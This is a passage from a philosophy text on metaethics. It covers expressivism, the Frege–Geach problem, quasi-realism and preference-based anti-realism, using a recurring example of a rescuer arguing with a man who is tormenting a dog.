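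Realists can easily explain how "even my deepest moral view might be mistaken" could be true, because they think moral facts don't depend on our opinions, so all of us could get them wrong. That independence also makes it harder for realists to explain how we ever get them right. The error theorist goes further and says that her deepest moral view, if she still has one, *is* mistaken. But someone who says that her deepest view might be mistaken usually hopes to find a better one. The rescuer, for example, might wonder whether she has been wrong to think that only an animal's pain matters and not its freedom. An error theorist can't hope for that kind of correction, because she thinks any moral view that replaced the old one would also be untrue.

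Every realist can accept the claim that "a fact that no attitude creates explains why it is wrong" on the easy reading, where the fact is the dog's agony. Naturalists are the most comfortable with the hard reading. They might say that the act's wrongness helps to explain why onlookers are outraged, while relaxed realists tend to doubt that moral facts explain anything outside morality. The error theorist rejects the claim on both readings, because she thinks there is no wrongness for the agony to explain. She still believes that the dog is in agony, and she can sincerely tell the torturer so.

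## Expressivism and quasi-realism

An error theorist who confronts the torturer avoids the word "wrong", because she thinks it commits her to facts that don't exist. Expressivists think she has misunderstood the word. If people who call an act wrong aren't trying to describe a moral fact, the lack of moral facts doesn't make them mistaken, and the rescuer can still call the act wrong.

### Expressing disapproval and reporting it

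Before offering his own view in *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer rejected the view that "this is wrong" means "I disapprove of this", which people often take to be expressivism. If it were correct, a man who confessed that he sometimes approved of things that were wrong would be contradicting himself, and he isn't. "Wrong" can't mean that most people disapprove either, because there is no contradiction in calling a popular practice wrong.

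Ayer relied instead on the difference between expressing a feeling and saying that one has it. Someone can say "I am bored", but he can also show his boredom by his tone and gestures while talking about something else. In the same way, a moral judgement can show how the speaker feels without being a claim about the speaker. Suppose the rescuer says that kindness is a virtue, and the torturer answers, "You don't really approve of kindness." If she had been reporting her approval, he would be contradicting her, but according to Ayer he has changed the subject.

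Ayer accepted that, on this theory, two people who express different feelings about tormenting dogs don't contradict each other, and it makes no sense to ask which of them is right. He argued that what look like disputes about values are really disputes about facts, such as someone's motives or the effects of an act. We hope that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to feel as we do, and he usually does, because most of the people we argue with had an upbringing like ours. If he doesn't, we run out of arguments and "finally resort to mere abuse". So on Ayer's view, if the torturer agrees that the dog is in agony and carries on, he and the rescuer have nothing left to dispute, which is hard to believe because they seem to disagree most at that point.

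### Disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave a better account of moral disputes in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He describes two people planning an evening out, one of whom wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony concert. Neither believes anything false, but they disagree in an ordinary sense, because their wishes conflict and neither is content to leave the other's unchanged. Facts can help settle the matter. One might point out that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the other that Toscanini is conducting. But they could know everything about both events and still want different things. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest", and later "disagreement in attitude".

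The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes disagreement *in* attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes. If the rescuer and the torturer were arguing about whether she really disapproves of what he's doing, they would be disagreeing about her attitudes. He could concede that she disapproves, and that nearly everyone else does too, and they would still disagree in attitude about what should happen to the dog.

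This gives expressivists an answer to Enoch's comparison with chocolate. Different tastes in chocolate don't clash, because each person can buy their own, but the rescuer and the torturer can't both get their way with the same dog. Stevenson's definition seems to require that somebody wants to change the other person's mind, and the philosopher Michael Ridge objects that two people can disagree without knowing of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Stevenson was describing the activity of having a disagreement, not the state of being in disagreement. In the second sense, the rescuer also disagrees with a man tormenting a dog a thousand miles away.

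So an expressivist can say that moral disputes are genuine conflicts. But the person who wants to see the film doesn't think that the concertgoer is *mistaken*, while the rescuer does think this of the torturer. Stevenson's account leaves out this part of the rescuer's view.

Brand Blanshard raised a different worry in 1949. Suppose a rabbit has been caught in a trap for days, in terrible pain, and nobody knows. If badness is a matter of attitudes, its agony apparently isn't bad until somebody disapproves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this confuses a theory of what it is to *think* something bad with a theory of what makes it bad. Stevenson offered only the first. What makes the rabbit's suffering bad is itself an ethical question, about what to disapprove of, and people can disapprove of suffering that nobody witnesses. Quasi-realists later relied heavily on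 this reply.

These early expressivists had to give up several of the test sentences. The rescuer can still say "this is wrong", but on Ayer's view she can't add that it is true. Ayer agreed that public approval can't make an act right, but only because he thought moral judgements have "no objective validity whatsoever", so he couldn't affirm that the act would be wrong even if everyone approved. He also couldn't allow that her deepest moral view might be mistaken. Stevenson later proposed a modest reading of the claim that one's moral views might be mistaken, on which saying that some of the things I approve of may not be right shows that I'm prepared to change my mind in response to considerations I haven't yet met. He did not explain in any detail what it means to say that someone has a reason.

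### The Frege–Geach problem

The sentence about everyone approving presents the early expressivists with another difficulty, because it uses "wrong" to talk about a merely imagined case. The same difficulty arises for a very simple argument:

1. Tormenting the dog is wrong.
2. If tormenting the dog is wrong, getting your brother to torment it is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to torment it is wrong.

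Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion, but a simple expressivist has trouble explaining why. When the rescuer asserts the first premise, she expresses disapproval of tormenting the dog. She doesn't express it by asserting the second, since even the torturer could agree that *if* it were wrong to torment the dog, it would be no better to get his brother to do it. So if the disapproval is the meaning of "tormenting the dog is wrong", those words mean one thing in the first premise and something else after "if". The argument would then rely on an ambiguity. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares it to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because Barclays is a bank and a bank is the shore of a body of water.

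Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised this objection in the 1960s. Geach credited the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, who had distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, stresses that the difficulty extends beyond sentences containing "if". We can ask whether tormenting the dog is wrong, deny that it is, or wonder about it, and in each case "wrong" behaves exactly as "green" does, which is surprising if the two words have different kinds of meaning.

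R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that everybody faces a version of this problem. Someone who says "the grass is not green" isn't saying that the grass is green, but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. It contributes the same thing to both sentences, and "not" accounts for the difference. An expressivist can likewise say that "wrong" always contributes the attitude it is suited to express, whether or not the speaker is expressing that attitude. Schroeder accepts this as far as it goes, but Hare didn't say what words like "not" and "if" do to the attitudes. For example, a rule that turned every negated sentence into a promise to get married before July would give "not" a constant meaning, but the wrong one. An expressivist has to say what state of mind the conditional expresses, and then show why someone in that state who disapproves of tormenting the dog must also disapprove of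 getting a brother to do it.

### How Blackburn and Gibbard answer it

In 1984 Simon Blackburn proposed that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. The rescuer's second premise would express disapproval of anyone who disapproves of tormenting the dog but doesn't disapprove of getting a brother to torment it. If she then accepts the first premise and refuses the conclusion, she has the combination she disapproves of.

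Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this proposal makes too many arguments valid. Schroeder explains the point by changing the second premise. Suppose it were "It is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the dog without disapproving of getting your brother to torment it." In Blackburn's theory, this expresses the same attitude as the original conditional. But the new argument isn't valid, because someone can think it wrong to disapprove of one and not the other without being logically committed to the claim about the brother. A person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion would be failing to live up to her own standards, like someone who thinks lying is wrong and lies anyway, but she wouldn't be contradicting herself.

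Blackburn's later theory replaces this disapproval with commitments. Someone who accepts "either lying is wrong or stealing is wrong" is committed to disapproving of at least one of the two, and if she rules out one, she must accept the other. The rescuer's conditional commits her to either tolerating the dog's torment or disapproving of getting a brother to torment it. The first premise rules out tolerating it, so she is committed to the conclusion. Woods observes that this avoids van Roojen's objection, because the theory no longer uses disapproval of disapproval to explain "if".

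In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Allan Gibbard (2007) notes that two people could agree on all the facts of science, commit no error of logic, and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Gibbard thinks they disagree about how to live, which is a matter of what to plan. He offers this as an alternative to the view that only a special power of intuition could settle such a question. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reconciling Our Aims*, he also thinks that which conditions are ideal for planning is itself a planning question. So on his view, asking what people would plan if they were calm and well informed does not make the disagreement factual.

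Gibbard then uses plans to explain logic. A complete plan settles what to do in every possible situation. Nobody has such a plan, but we can describe a person's state of mind by saying which complete plans she has ruled out. On one version of the theory, to think an act wrong is to plan to blame people for it. Only four kinds of complete plan matter for the argument about the dog.

| Blame people for tormenting the dog? | Blame people for getting a brother to do it? | Which premise rules this plan out? |
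|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | The conditional |
| No | Yes | "Tormenting the dog is wrong" |
| No | No | "Tormenting the dog is wrong" |

Every remaining plan includes blaming people for getting a brother to do it, so the conclusion follows. Gibbard can also handle sentences that are partly moral and partly factual, because he pairs each complete plan with a complete description of the world. A passer-by who says "either that dog is a stuffed toy or this is wrong" rules out every pair in which the dog is real and the plan does not include blaming the man.

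### What the answers cost

Critics think that these theories assume what they are supposed to explain. The trouble is easiest to see with the word "not". The rescuer thinks that tormenting the dog is wrong. There are three places to put a "not" in that sentence:

- She does *not* think that tormenting the dog is wrong.
- She thinks that tormenting the dog is *not* wrong.
- She thinks that *not* tormenting the dog is wrong.

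"She thinks that tormenting the dog is wrong" has three places for a "not", but "she disapproves of tormenting the dog" has only two. She might not disapprove of tormenting it, or she might disapprove of not tormenting it. Neither is the same as thinking that tormenting it isn't wrong. Nicholas Unwin raised this problem in 1999, and expressivists usually respond that thinking an act isn't wrong is a separate attitude, tolerance. Schroeder asks why disapproving of an act should be inconsistent with tolerating it. We understand why two beliefs are inconsistent when they can't both be true. But disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes toward the same act, so the expressivist seems to be just stipulating that they are inconsistent. Similar problems arise with "and", "every", "possibly" and the past tense, and more arise when these are combined, so some expressivists end up with thousands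 of different attitudes. Schroeder compares this to saying that a complex sentence expresses whatever state of mind would give it the right logic.

Gibbard's theory has a related weakness. A complete plan leaves nothing open, so if it doesn't include blaming the man, it includes not blaming him. Woods notes that this makes the missing "not" easy to supply, but that real people's plans leave many things open.

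Schroeder has tried to build a better theory for expressivists, using a single attitude, being *for* something. To think that tormenting the dog is wrong is to be for blaming people for tormenting it, and this description has a place for each of the three "nots". But because "or" can join a moral sentence to an ordinary one, ordinary sentences have to express the same attitude. To believe that grass is green is then to be for proceeding as if grass is green. Schroeder himself concludes that the theory fails for words like "possibly" and for the tenses of verbs.

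Expressivists reply that every explanation of inconsistency has to stop somewhere. Schroeder stipulates that being for one thing clashes with being for its opposite, and nobody has a very good explanation of why inconsistent beliefs clash, either. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder take the clash between assent and dissent as basic and use it to explain "not". They argue that this requires no more assumptions than a theory like Schroeder's. If they are right, expressivists don't need to posit thousands of unexplained attitudes.

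Other philosophers have adopted hybrid theories, in which a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude. The rescuer might express the belief that tormenting the dog causes needless suffering, together with disapproval of whatever causes needless suffering. The beliefs then explain the logical relations between moral sentences. But as Woods remarks, the belief now explains so much that it's unclear what remains of expressivism's original appeal.

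Expressivists therefore have to construct a new theory of language, while their opponents can use the ordinary one, but they may still be able to reason about the dog's torment as other people do. Needing a new theory counts against expressivism, but it doesn't count in favour of moral facts, because error theorists can use the ordinary theory too.

### Earning the word "true"

Quasi-realists want the rescuer to be able to say everything a realist would ordinarily say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* describes two routes Blackburn has taken. The fast track starts from minimalism about truth, on which anyone entitled to say "this is wrong" may also say "it is true that this is wrong". Once moral sentences can be true, we can apparently put them into conditionals and arguments like any others. On the slow track, quasi-realists have to explain each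 kind of sentence separately, as Blackburn and Gibbard do for sentences with "if".

The fast track doesn't avoid the Frege–Geach problem. James Dreier shows why with an invented word, "hiyo". Suppose that people say "Bob is hiyo" to greet Bob. The sentence looks like a description, and we could even agree to say "it is true that Bob is hiyo" whenever we greet him. But this wouldn't help us understand "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton", because nobody knows what it would be to suppose a greeting. Minimalism therefore lets expressivists call moral sentences "true" only if those sentences already make sense in every context where expressivists might want to use them, and the slow track has to establish that they do.

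If quasi-realism succeeds, questions about moral truth become moral questions. In Blackburn's dialogue, the realist asks where truth is to be found. The quasi-realist responds by considering whether people must give part of their income to charity. If we decide that they must, then that's where we think the truth lies, and if we can't decide, we don't know where it lies. "There is no further question of truth", the quasi-realist says, although deciding may be very hard. He is describing what we think once we have decided, and isn't claiming that our decision creates the truth. Someone who has decided that people must give to charity thinks that those who disagree are mistaken. Quasi-realists can therefore supply the part of the rescuer's thought that Stevenson left out. She and the torturer have conflicting attitudes, and when she says that he is mistaken, she is taking her side of the conflict.

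### "Even if everyone approved"

Expressivists seem to have the most trouble with the claim that tormenting the dog would be wrong no matter what anyone thought. Berker divides Blackburn's treatment of such claims into four steps.

1. Blackburn treats "tormenting the dog is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to a conditional, "if we didn't disapprove of tormenting the dog, it wouldn't be wrong".
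2. He uses his theory of conditionals to say what state of mind this one expresses.
3. He uses his theory of negation to say what state of mind a person expresses by denying it.
4. As in his reply to Dworkin, he treats the conditional as a claim within morality and rejects it as repugnant.

Roughly, someone who accepts the conditional is willing to stop opposing cruelty to dogs wherever people have come to like it. The rescuer isn't, because her opposition is unconditional, as on Salinger's reading. When she imagines a town where everyone, including herself, enjoys watching people torment strays, she judges the tormenting by the attitudes she actually has, not by those she would have if she lived there. She can therefore sincerely say "it would be wrong even if everyone approved".

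The child's dislike of spinach, by contrast, *is* conditional, so expressivists can distinguish morality from taste without appealing to moral facts.

Critics usually object to the last step, arguing that morality still depends on us in a second, metaethical sense. The second and third steps can also be challenged, because they rely on theories of "if" and "not" that face the difficulties Schroeder describes.

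### Berker's objection about "because"

Berker thinks that Blackburn goes wrong at the first step. As DePaul's example about maximising happiness showed, we can't tell from a true conditional of this kind what explains what. So Blackburn has explained what it means to say that cruelty would still be wrong if we approved of it, but not what it means to say that cruelty is, or isn't, wrong *because* we disapprove of it.

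Blackburn might answer that he needs only part of the equivalence. If the "because" claim implies the conditional, then by rejecting the conditional he also rejects the claim. Berker replies that even this implication is doubtful, because if what actually makes an act wrong were absent, something else might make it wrong instead. Suppose a villager believes that acts are wrong because the village disapproves of them, but that if the village had no opinion, the king's disapproval would make them wrong. He can agree that tormenting the dog would still be wrong if the village didn't mind, and still think that its wrongness depends on what the village thinks.

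The gap matters well beyond disputes about objectivity. People constantly say that an act is wrong because it hurts someone, or that a law is unjust because it favours the rich. Quasi-realists can allow the rescuer to say that tormenting the dog is wrong, but if they can't explain "because" claims like these, they have no account of what she means when she says why it is wrong.

Berker offers expressivists a way to fill the gap, developing an idea that C. S. Jenkins and Neil Sinclair had touched on. "Because" has two uses. In "Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died", it introduces what makes something the case. In "she dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", it introduces the basis on which someone holds an attitude. Expressivists already accept that people hold attitudes on some basis, so they can explain moral uses of "because" in those terms. When the rescuer says that tormenting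 the dog is wrong because it causes pain, she expresses disapproval of the act, based on her belief that it causes pain.

This neat repair explains why nobody can sincerely say "it's wrong because it causes pain" without also accepting that it's wrong and that it causes pain, since the speaker needs both the disapproval and the belief. It works for Gibbard too, because people make plans for reasons, such as planning to pack now because otherwise they'll miss the train. It also preserves Blackburn's answer to the charge that morality depends on us. Someone who says that tormenting the dog is wrong because we disapprove of it expresses disapproval based on a belief about what we disapprove of. The rescuer instead objects because of what the torment does to the dog, and she can be as scornful as Blackburn of people who would object only because others do. She can reply in the same way to a critic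 who says that our love of dogs makes their pain matter morally.

But Berker finds a further problem. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A similar question arises about the rescuer's disapproval of tormenting the dog. She can now deny that her disapproval makes it wrong, but she should also be able to say, "I disapprove of it because it's wrong." For an expressivist, to believe that something is wrong *is* to disapprove of it, so she seems to be saying that she disapproves of tormenting the dog because she disapproves of it.

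Gibbard and Gideon Rosen both suggested to Berker that the rescuer shouldn't say "I disapprove of it because it's wrong". She should say that she disapproves because it causes pain or because it's cruel, for example. Blackburn's dialogue supports a similar answer. Its quasi-realist accuses the realist of "sticking a fifth wheel into the mix" by looking at a horrible act, then consulting a separate realm of moral facts, and only then feeling horrified. Berker replies that the two explanations are compatible, since the pain might be the rescuer's basis for thinking the act wrong, and its wrongness her basis for disapproving. Berker also replies that even if nobody ought to say the sentence, people understand it, and a theory of moral language should explain what it means.

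That second reply is hard to resist, but expressivists might have a better answer than the ones Berker considers. He points out that a man can be wrong about why he disapproves of kicking dogs. He may think it's because kicking them is wrong, when he is really trying to please his wife, who loves them. This suggests that the sentence contrasts good grounds for disapproving with irrelevant ones. Perhaps the rescuer means that she disapproves because of the features that *make* the act wrong, such as the pain, and not for some other reason. Berker's own proposal gives expressivists an account of what "make" means there. On this reading, her disapproval is based on the dog's pain and not on itself. The reading may not work for every such sentence, but the problem looks less hopeless than Berker suggests.

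### How the view sounds in conversation

Blackburn's dialogue shows what quasi-realism adds to expressivism by giving each view its own speaker. Under pressure from the realist, the expressivist wonders whether people should stop saying that things are good or bad, since such talk makes it sound as if morality has authority over us. The quasi-realist sees no need to stop. The realist said that after the concentration camps people needed to say that these things *really* were evil, not just that we call them evil. The quasi-realist agrees that they really were evil. He takes "really" as a way of insisting that horror and disgust are "the reactions to have", and that the matter isn't even open to debate.

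The realist also asks, as the torturer might, who is to say that one person is right and another wrong. The quasi-realist answers, "we are!" People raise moral questions for themselves and have to find answers they can defend. He also denies that each side has its own truth. If one person thinks that everyone ought to give a tenth of their income to charity and another thinks they needn't, a relativist who declares them both right has only avoided saying where he stands on charity. The rescuer could make much the same objection to a bystander who tells her that tormenting dogs is wrong for her but not for the man doing it, since the bystander still has to decide whether to help her stop him.

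The dialogue also makes the Frege–Geach problem seem less exotic. A football fan can express contempt for Tottenham by sneering or by saying "Tottenham sucks". He can't put a sneer after "if", but he can say that if Tottenham sucks, Everton is even worse, and nobody concludes from this that "sucks" names a mysterious property of football teams. The example makes it plausible that language turns attitudes into something we can reason with, but it doesn't explain how, which is what Schroeder asks for.

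Blackburn's quasi-realist ends by diagnosing realism as "a hankering after authority", left over from belief in God, among people who are frightened of having to choose how to live. This may be true of some realists, but a person who wants something to be true can also have good reasons for believing it. The quasi-realist's better argument is that the realist's extra facts make no difference to what anyone should say about the camps. A realist would answer that those facts affect whether the quasi-realist's horror is correct. The quasi-realist agrees that it is correct, but means this as a moral judgement too.

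### The test sentences

A quasi-realist can say "this is wrong" and "it is true that it is wrong". If she has a workable account of conditionals, she can also say "it would be wrong even if everyone approved", in the same tone as a realist and with the same examples to defend it. Critics have therefore asked what distinguishes her from a realist.

She can also tell the torturer, "You have a reason to stop, whatever you want." On a view like Gibbard's, she is expressing a plan to give weight to an animal's pain, and the plan covers even the case of being someone who doesn't care about animals. She can say this sincerely without first finding something the torturer wants, though he may not see any reason to listen.

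The claim "Even my deepest moral view might be mistaken" is harder for an expressivist to explain. Like Stevenson, she can use it to express a readiness to revise her views in light of things she hasn't considered. That makes good sense of doubts about particular judgements, but it is less clear what would count as an improvement to the outlook she uses to judge improvements.

Berker's account of "because" lets the expressivist accept the easy reading of "a fact that no attitude creates explains why it is wrong". The dog's agony is such a fact, and she disapproves of the torment on the basis of it. She has much less need for the hard reading, since by Dreier's test an expressivist explains her judgement without mentioning wrongness. "I disapprove of it because it's wrong" is so awkward for her because the wrongness itself seems to explain her disapproval.

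## Preference-based anti-realism

Preference-based anti-realists think that "this is wrong" describes how an act relates to what somebody wants or values, whereas expressivists do without moral facts by denying that it describes anything. Such descriptions can be true in the ordinary way, so preference-based anti-realists don't need a new theory of logic or a special theory of truth. But they have to say whose wants count. These might be the speaker's, the torturer's, or the ones they share, and the answer greatly affects what the rescuer can tell the torturer.

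### Reporting one's own disapproval

The simplest version, on which "this is wrong" means "I disapprove of this", has defenders. *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, an essay by a Substack writer known as Travis Talks, answers the usual complaints against it. Versions that appeal to what the speaker would feel if well informed can also handle Ayer's example of a man who admits that he approves of things that are wrong. On these versions, he means that he approves of things he would disapprove of if he knew more.

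People also disapprove of many things that they don't consider immoral. In the essay's example, most of us find the thought of our relatives having sex repugnant but don't think they do wrong. So a subjectivist has to say which kind of disapproval she means. She might mean the kind that comes with wanting everyone to refrain from the act and being ready to blame those who don't. The rescuer feels this way about torturing dogs.

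Critics often ask why a subjectivist would impose her preferences on anyone else. She has a reason to when her preferences are about what other people do. The essay's author likes a particular vegan pesto but has no wish for other people to eat it, and so doesn't force it on a brother who dislikes it. The author's wish about suffering concerns what everybody does, and so includes stopping other people from causing it. Similarly, someone who wants all dogs to be safe from torture has a motive to interfere with a torturer, whether or not any objective fact supports her preference.

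The simple version gives the rescuer little to say to the torturer. If "this is wrong" only reports her disapproval, she is telling him something about herself. Unless he cares what she thinks of him, he learns nothing that bears on what he is doing to the dog.

### Harman on shared commitments

In Gilbert Harman's relativism, moral criticism appeals to something that the speaker and the person she criticises share. He set out this view in a 1975 article, translated into Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. He argues that it also makes no sense to ask whether it was wrong of someone to do something, except in relation to an agreement. A group can have such an agreement without anyone signing or saying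 anything, as long as each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well.

Harman applies this only to judgements that someone ought to have acted differently or that it was wrong *of him* to act as he did, which he calls inner judgements. He analyses them as having four parts: an agent, an act, some considerations, and some motivating attitudes. "You ought to stop" means roughly that, given your attitudes and the considerations at hand, the best reasons support stopping. The speaker normally doesn't mention the attitudes, because she assumes that she, the agent and anyone listening all share them.

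Harman thinks it sounds odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, because the remark is too *weak*. We can say that Hitler was evil and that what he did was wrong. But "it was wrong of him" implies that he had reasons to refrain which could have moved him, and his conduct suggests that he was beyond being moved by any such reasons. Harman doesn't think the scale of the crime explains the oddity, since we could more naturally make inner judgements about Stalin, another mass murderer. Someone with a favourable view of Stalin might imagine that he dreaded killing millions but believed that the alternative was even worse. She could then say that it was still wrong of him, since, as she imagines him, he was sensitive to the reasons against it.

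Harman's other example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, whom the firm has sent to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. The killer grew up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, so moral arguments would only amuse him. Harman describes such people as "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations" (quoted by Lomasky in *Harman's Moral Relativism*). He concludes that telling the killer he ought not to kill Ortcutt would be a misuse of language.

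Lomasky answers that telling the killer so is pointless but not a misuse of language. If a car hits a pedestrian, it is senseless to tell the car that it ought not to have done so, because a car can't respond to any "ought". But the killer would understand and agree if told that he *ought* to kill Ortcutt and get it over with, and if that sentence makes sense, so does its denial. There can also be a point in saying it to someone else. Lomasky imagines a listener who hates murder but worries that the killer has promised to do the job, and who might be relieved to hear that the killer still ought not to do it. This seems right. The rescuer could likewise have good reason to say "it's wrong of him" to a hesitating bystander, even if the torturer would only laugh.

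Harman also has to explain how a dog can benefit from an agreement it never joined. He says that concern for animals comes from a need for coherence, because it would be arbitrary to plan to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals. He thinks our attitudes to animals are weak and wavering because coherence is only one influence on us. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), he uses cruelty to animals as an example of something that morality forbids to some people and not to others. He assumes that a moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or a mental defect. A typical middle-class American accepts a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. Based on Richard Brandt's study of Hopi ethics, Harman thinks that a typical Hopi does not accept so strong a demand, and that no ignorance or confusion explains this.

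Harman's evidence that morality rests on agreement is that this would explain why most people treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. For example, most people think it would be wrong for a doctor to cut up one patient and use the organs to save five others. Harman argues that everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose from a demanding rule of mutual aid, so implicit bargaining produces a strict rule against harm and a weak rule of mutual aid. Lomasky objects that a man who is strong but poor has little to gain from a non-aggression pact with someone who is weak but rich. This damages Harman's account of bargaining, but not his claim that moral criticism presupposes shared attitudes, since people could come to share them in other ways.

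### Foot on morality and etiquette

If Harman is right, the rescuer may have to give up saying "you ought to stop" when the torturer doesn't care. Philippa Foot thought that the rescuer could go on saying it, but that this wouldn't show that the torturer had a reason to stop. Her *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) starts from a distinction that Kant made famous. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train and then learn that he isn't going that way, we take the advice back, but we don't take back "you shouldn't torture dogs" when the listener says that he enjoys it.

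Foot uses an example from etiquette to show that a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it. Etiquette requires a reply in the third person to an invitation written in the third person. The rule still applies to a man who thinks it is nonsense, yet hardly anyone supposes that he therefore has a reason to follow it. The moral "should" might work the same way, so we can't infer, as many philosophers do, that morality gives everyone a reason to act just because it applies to everyone. A man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because in Foot's view acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes, and cruelty may serve his.

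People feel that morality binds them in a way that etiquette doesn't. Foot suggests this feeling may come from how strictly we teach morality. We can feel that we *have to* do something although nothing compels us, just as someone can feel as if he is falling without moving downwards.

Kant would have worried that a morality based on what people want must be selfish. Foot replies that he was wrong to think people act for their own pleasure unless they act from duty. People often care about the suffering of others for its own sake. The rescuer wants the dog to stop hurting, rather than to gain a reputation for kindness or a warm feeling. Her reason to help depends on what she wants, but it isn't about herself. Such ends can also inspire great devotion, which etiquette can't. Hauptli (2013), in notes on Foot's article, quotes her example of the people of Leningrad, who defended their city through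 the siege. Only their devotion to the city kept them there, and they might not have had it.

### Finlay, Street and the choice of a standard

Stephen Finlay analyses "ought" by looking at ordinary advice. In an example from a review of his book *Confusion of Tongues* in *Analysis*, someone tells a person kicking a photocopier, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Strictly, the sentence only states what scanning requires, but the speaker also uses it to recommend logging in. Finlay thinks all normative language is like this. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, he takes "good" to mean roughly that something has properties that help bring about whatever end is relevant in the conversation.

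In moral talk, speakers usually leave the end unstated. When the rescuer says "you ought to stop", she might mean that stopping is what it takes for the dog not to suffer. The torturer can't deny this. If she had said "if you want the dog not to suffer, you ought to stop", he could have answered that he doesn't want that. By leaving the end out, she treats him as someone who already shares it, so to resist he has to declare that he doesn't.

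He might agree that he ought to stop, in that sense, and then ask whether he has a *reason* to, and whether the reason *matters*. Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, complains that philosophers repeat the same moves in this way with one word after another, and he blames an ambiguity that all these words share. If Finlay is right, a more emphatic word won't help the rescuer, and she would do better to say which end she has in mind.

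Sharon Street's constructivism takes the agent's own values as the standard. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, summarises it as the view that a person ought to do whatever follows from all of her normative commitments once she has considered them together and adjusted them to fit. So the torturer can be badly wrong about what he has reason to do. He might value courage and think he is showing it, when he would realise with a moment's thought that hurting a tied-up dog isn't brave. But on this view he can't be wrong about a value that none of his other values gives him any ground to question.

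Kantymir objects that personal values can't account for the authority of morality. When we wince at an act of cruelty, it seems to us that something about the act makes it wrong, not our own soft-heartedness. Street can agree that we are reacting to the act. But Kantymir also objects that morality seems to have authority over people whatever they value. To explain this impression, Street would need an account like Foot's, on which it comes from our upbringing. That would explain why we have the impression even if it is false, but it wouldn't show that it is false.

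Some anti-realists don't commit to any one standard. They think a moral question has no definite answer until the speaker specifies a standard, such as the amount of suffering an action causes or the rules people would agree to live under. The answer can then be as factual as any other. Two people arguing about eating meat may therefore be answering different questions if one judges by suffering and the other by agreed rules, which needn't mention animals. This difficulty rarely arises with torturing a stray dog for fun, because nearly every standard people actually use condemns it.

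### How persuasion works without objective badness

If the rescuer can't appeal to a badness that holds whatever anyone wants, she can still argue with the torturer. She has five things to try:

1. Correct any factual mistakes that make the act seem acceptable to him.
2. Find something that he already wants or values.
3. Show him that what he is doing works against it.
4. If he also has ends that favour the act, point out that they conflict, and ask which he cares about more.
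5. Make the dog's experience vivid to him, so that he doesn't merely know about it.

None of these steps requires the premise that the act is objectively wrong. How much they help her depends on what the man is like.

Suppose that he likes animals but thinks that dogs barely feel pain and that the yelping is a sort of reflex. Then they already share the relevant end, and she only has to correct his facts. She can point out that the dog is trembling and trying to crawl away, and that it flinches before he touches it, which a reflex wouldn't explain. Once he believes her, he has the same reason to stop as she has to intervene. Harman thinks that in many moral disputes, people likewise agree on the basic commitments and argue about what these imply in a particular case.

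Now suppose he knows that the dog is in pain. He has a dog of his own and sat up with it when it was ill, but tonight he is drunk and showing off to his friends. He already has the end of sparing dogs pain, but he is neglecting it. The rescuer might ask what he would do to someone who treated his own dog like this. If he answers that this one is only a stray, she can ask whether strays feel less pain.

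Harman describes the same kind of argument on a larger scale. He imagines a society in which everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, although other parts of their shared morality imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that the slaves are subhuman hides this conflict, just as the phrase "only a stray" hides the conflict in the torturer's principles. When someone exposes the myth, the members of the society can see that they have been violating their own principles, and they may change their practice.

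Once the conflict is exposed, he could resolve it by deciding that he has been too sentimental about his own dog. Harman's account of practical reasoning gives some hope that he won't. Harman thinks that people try to make their attitudes coherent with as little change as possible, while still satisfying their basic desires, and giving up an evening's amusement would be a much smaller change for this man than ceasing to love his dog. Making the stray's pain vivid may also help, since he has the concern but isn't paying attention. If the rescuer can get him to look at the stray's face, that concern may be enough to make him stop. On Street's view, she has then shown him a reason that he already had, whereas a threat to call the police would have given him a new one.

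Finally, suppose he has never cared about any animal. He isn't confused about the facts, and he enjoys the dog's pain. The rescuer can look for other things he wants. Perhaps he wants his friends to admire him and they are starting to look disgusted, or perhaps he would hate to go to prison. Such arguments can be honest and may save the dog tonight, but nothing they appeal to would stop him from doing the same thing in private. Foot observes that a man who is honest only because it benefits him doesn't have the virtue of honesty, and a man who spares the dog to stay out of prison isn't kind.

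A vivid description of the dog's terror might still make him feel some pity. But the rescuer would then have changed what he wants, not shown him a reason he already had. If that fails too, a preference-based anti-realist has no further reason to offer him. She can still take the dog away and appeal to the bystanders, who probably do care.

### Would genocide be permissible if people approved of it?

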